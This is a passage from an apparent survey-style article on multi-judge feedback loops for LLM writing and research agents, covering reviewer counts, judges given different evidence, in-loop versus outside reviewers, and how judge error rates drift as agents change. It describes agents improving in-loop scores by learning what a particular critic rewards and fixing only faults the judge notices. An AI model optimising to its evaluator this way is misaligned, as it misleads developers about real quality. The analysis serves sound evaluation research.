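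Zhou and colleagues also point out that revision after six reviews beat the original draft more consistently than revision after one. With ARIS, it did so in 92.5% to 97.5% of comparisons, compared with 75% to 90% after one review. These rates measure how often a paper improved but not by how much, so the direct comparison of the two revisions is the better test.

RoundtableReview sent about four comments per paper, while the single reviewer sent 15 to 18. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred ARIS's papers for depth when ARIS received the single reviewer's longer list (70.0% against 17.5%) and for clarity when it received the shorter one (65.0% against 17.5%). Both preferences reversed with PaperOrchestra. The same kind of review can evidently affect writing agents differently, so a developer can't choose the number of judges without testing them on the agent that will receive their critiques.

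The experiment has several reviewers that can search, and it returns their critiques to the writers. But the writers worked from fixed experiment logs, so their task was quite different from answering a question by browsing the web. Both sides used GLM-5.2, so a better underlying model can't explain any difference. This doesn't separate the effects of roles, searches, discussion and filtering, and six reviewers that also debate and vote cost much more to run than one.

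### Giving judges different evidence

Judges can also differ in what they are allowed to see. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a document-writing system with two judges. The Corroborator reads the draft and its sources, and rejects the draft if any claim lacks support. Once a draft passes, the Critic assesses whether it is clear, coherent and complete. The Critic has no function for opening the sources, so it can't consult them even if instructed to.

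Someone who has read the sources may fill gaps in the draft without noticing. For the Larkford answer, a judge with the council's guide could find the expiry date, while a judge without the guide would be in the user's position and might ask which year the £40 price applies to. Their errors should overlap less than those of two judges with the same record, although Waites did not measure this.

Over 474 small projects, the Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it checked. A judge that tossed a coin would also reject about half, so the nearly even split does not establish that the checks discriminate properly, as Waites suggests. Measuring recall or the false-alarm rate would require independent labels.

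The paper also reports a 79% improvement in quality, an average gain of 25 points out of 100 across 98 projects. The Critic awarded those scores, and the system kept revising until they reached 85, so the gain partly reflects the writer learning what this Critic rewards. One task asked for a literature review from search results that contained little more than titles. The Corroborator rejected the first two drafts, and the Critic gave an honest bibliography 28, then gave 85 to a refusal that suggested alternatives. The refusal was reasonable, but nobody outside the loop scored it, and the system had access to theory that would have encouraged refusing. Waites used no control group and calls for experiments with one.

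Other developers have added outside reviewers for this reason. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes rising scores from the reviewer inside its loop as unsurprising and also checks the papers with other reviewers. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports scores from reviewers inside and outside the loop for a research agent that can run experiments and search the literature. One paper started with a 6 from the reviewer in the loop and then received 4, 4, 6, 6 and 4 over five rounds, while its score from a separate reviewer fell from 6.8 to 6.5. Another paper never scored more than one point above its starting score inside the loop, but its score from the separate reviewer rose from 4.3 to 6.9.

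### The missing comparison at equal cost

The table shows which parts of the 2024 question each of the main feedback studies tested.

| Study | Several judges | Agent with a search tool | Critiques returned | Several judges and one at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, from expert criteria | No |
| Sabharwal and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, from expert criteria | No |
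| Yang and colleagues | Three peers in one arrangement | No | Yes | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six | Search for reviewers, fixed logs for writers | Yes | No |
| Waites | Two, with different evidence | No, supplied documents | Yes | No |

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) shows one way to control for compute. It compares two paper-reviewing methods that use essentially the same number of model calls and output tokens. One method produced a longer list of concerns and more than twice the other's rate of serious over-criticism. Critiques can therefore differ greatly even when compute is matched, but the comparison does not cover revised papers.

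Judges may account for only a small part of a feedback loop's cost. In *AppliedScientist*, five rounds on one paper cost about $65, and most of the model expense came from the agent's work. Adding judges to such a loop might be cheap compared with another round.

### Judge accuracy after the agent changes

Developers often measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its verdicts on every version of an agent. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) explain in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that this can fail because a judge's accuracy depends on the trajectories it reads, and a changed agent produces different ones. Their paper contains no feedback loop and relies mainly on simulations, but its argument applies to any loop that makes an agent search longer or write differently.

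Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges on web-agent runs that experts had labelled. On the shortest third of the runs, the judges wrongly rejected 12% to 16% of the successful ones. On the longest third, which included runs that hit a length limit, the judges wrongly rejected 52% to 82%. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and length itself may not be the cause of the higher error rate.

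Suppose a judge accepts a share A of correct runs and flags a share R of faulty ones. If it accepts a share p of all runs, the usual estimate of the agent's success rate is:

(p + R − 1) / (A + R − 1)

With A = 90% and R = 80%, a judge that accepts 55% of runs implies a success rate of 50%. Now suppose critiques raise the agent's real success rate to 60% but also make its runs longer, and the judge accepts only 70% of correct long runs. It will accept 50% of all runs:

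0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

With the old error rates, the formula gives a success rate of 43%, so the developer sees a drop of seven points even though the agent has improved by ten.

The error can also make the loop look more effective than it is, because critiques lead the agent to fix only the faults that judges notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 citation errors, of which the judge catches 90%, and 100 reading errors, of which it catches 30%. The judge's overall recall is 60%. If the agent repairs everything the judge flags, 10 citation errors and 70 reading errors remain. A fresh check with the same detection rates would catch 9 of the citation errors and 21 of the reading errors, so recall would fall to 37.5% (30 of 80). A developer who still assumes 60% recall will underestimate how many faults are left.

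Calling the same judge more times doesn't generally fix this. One of the three judges accepted 88% of successful short runs and 36% of successful long ones. If its repeated verdicts were independent and equally accurate within each group, a majority vote over three calls would widen the gap, accepting 96% of the short runs and 30% of the long ones.

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of the new agent's runs. In their simulation with four agents, a correction that used fixed error rates was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. In another simulation, labelling a random 12% of the runs kept the average error at about two points. They also give a method for checking results repeatedly as labels arrive, but its guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't change. A developer who revises the agent's prompts after each batch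 of critiques would need new labels for each version.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains the critic alongside the agent so that its advice stays current as the agent's behaviour changes. The critic is given each attempt's official score before it writes feedback, but a judge of open-ended research has no such score.
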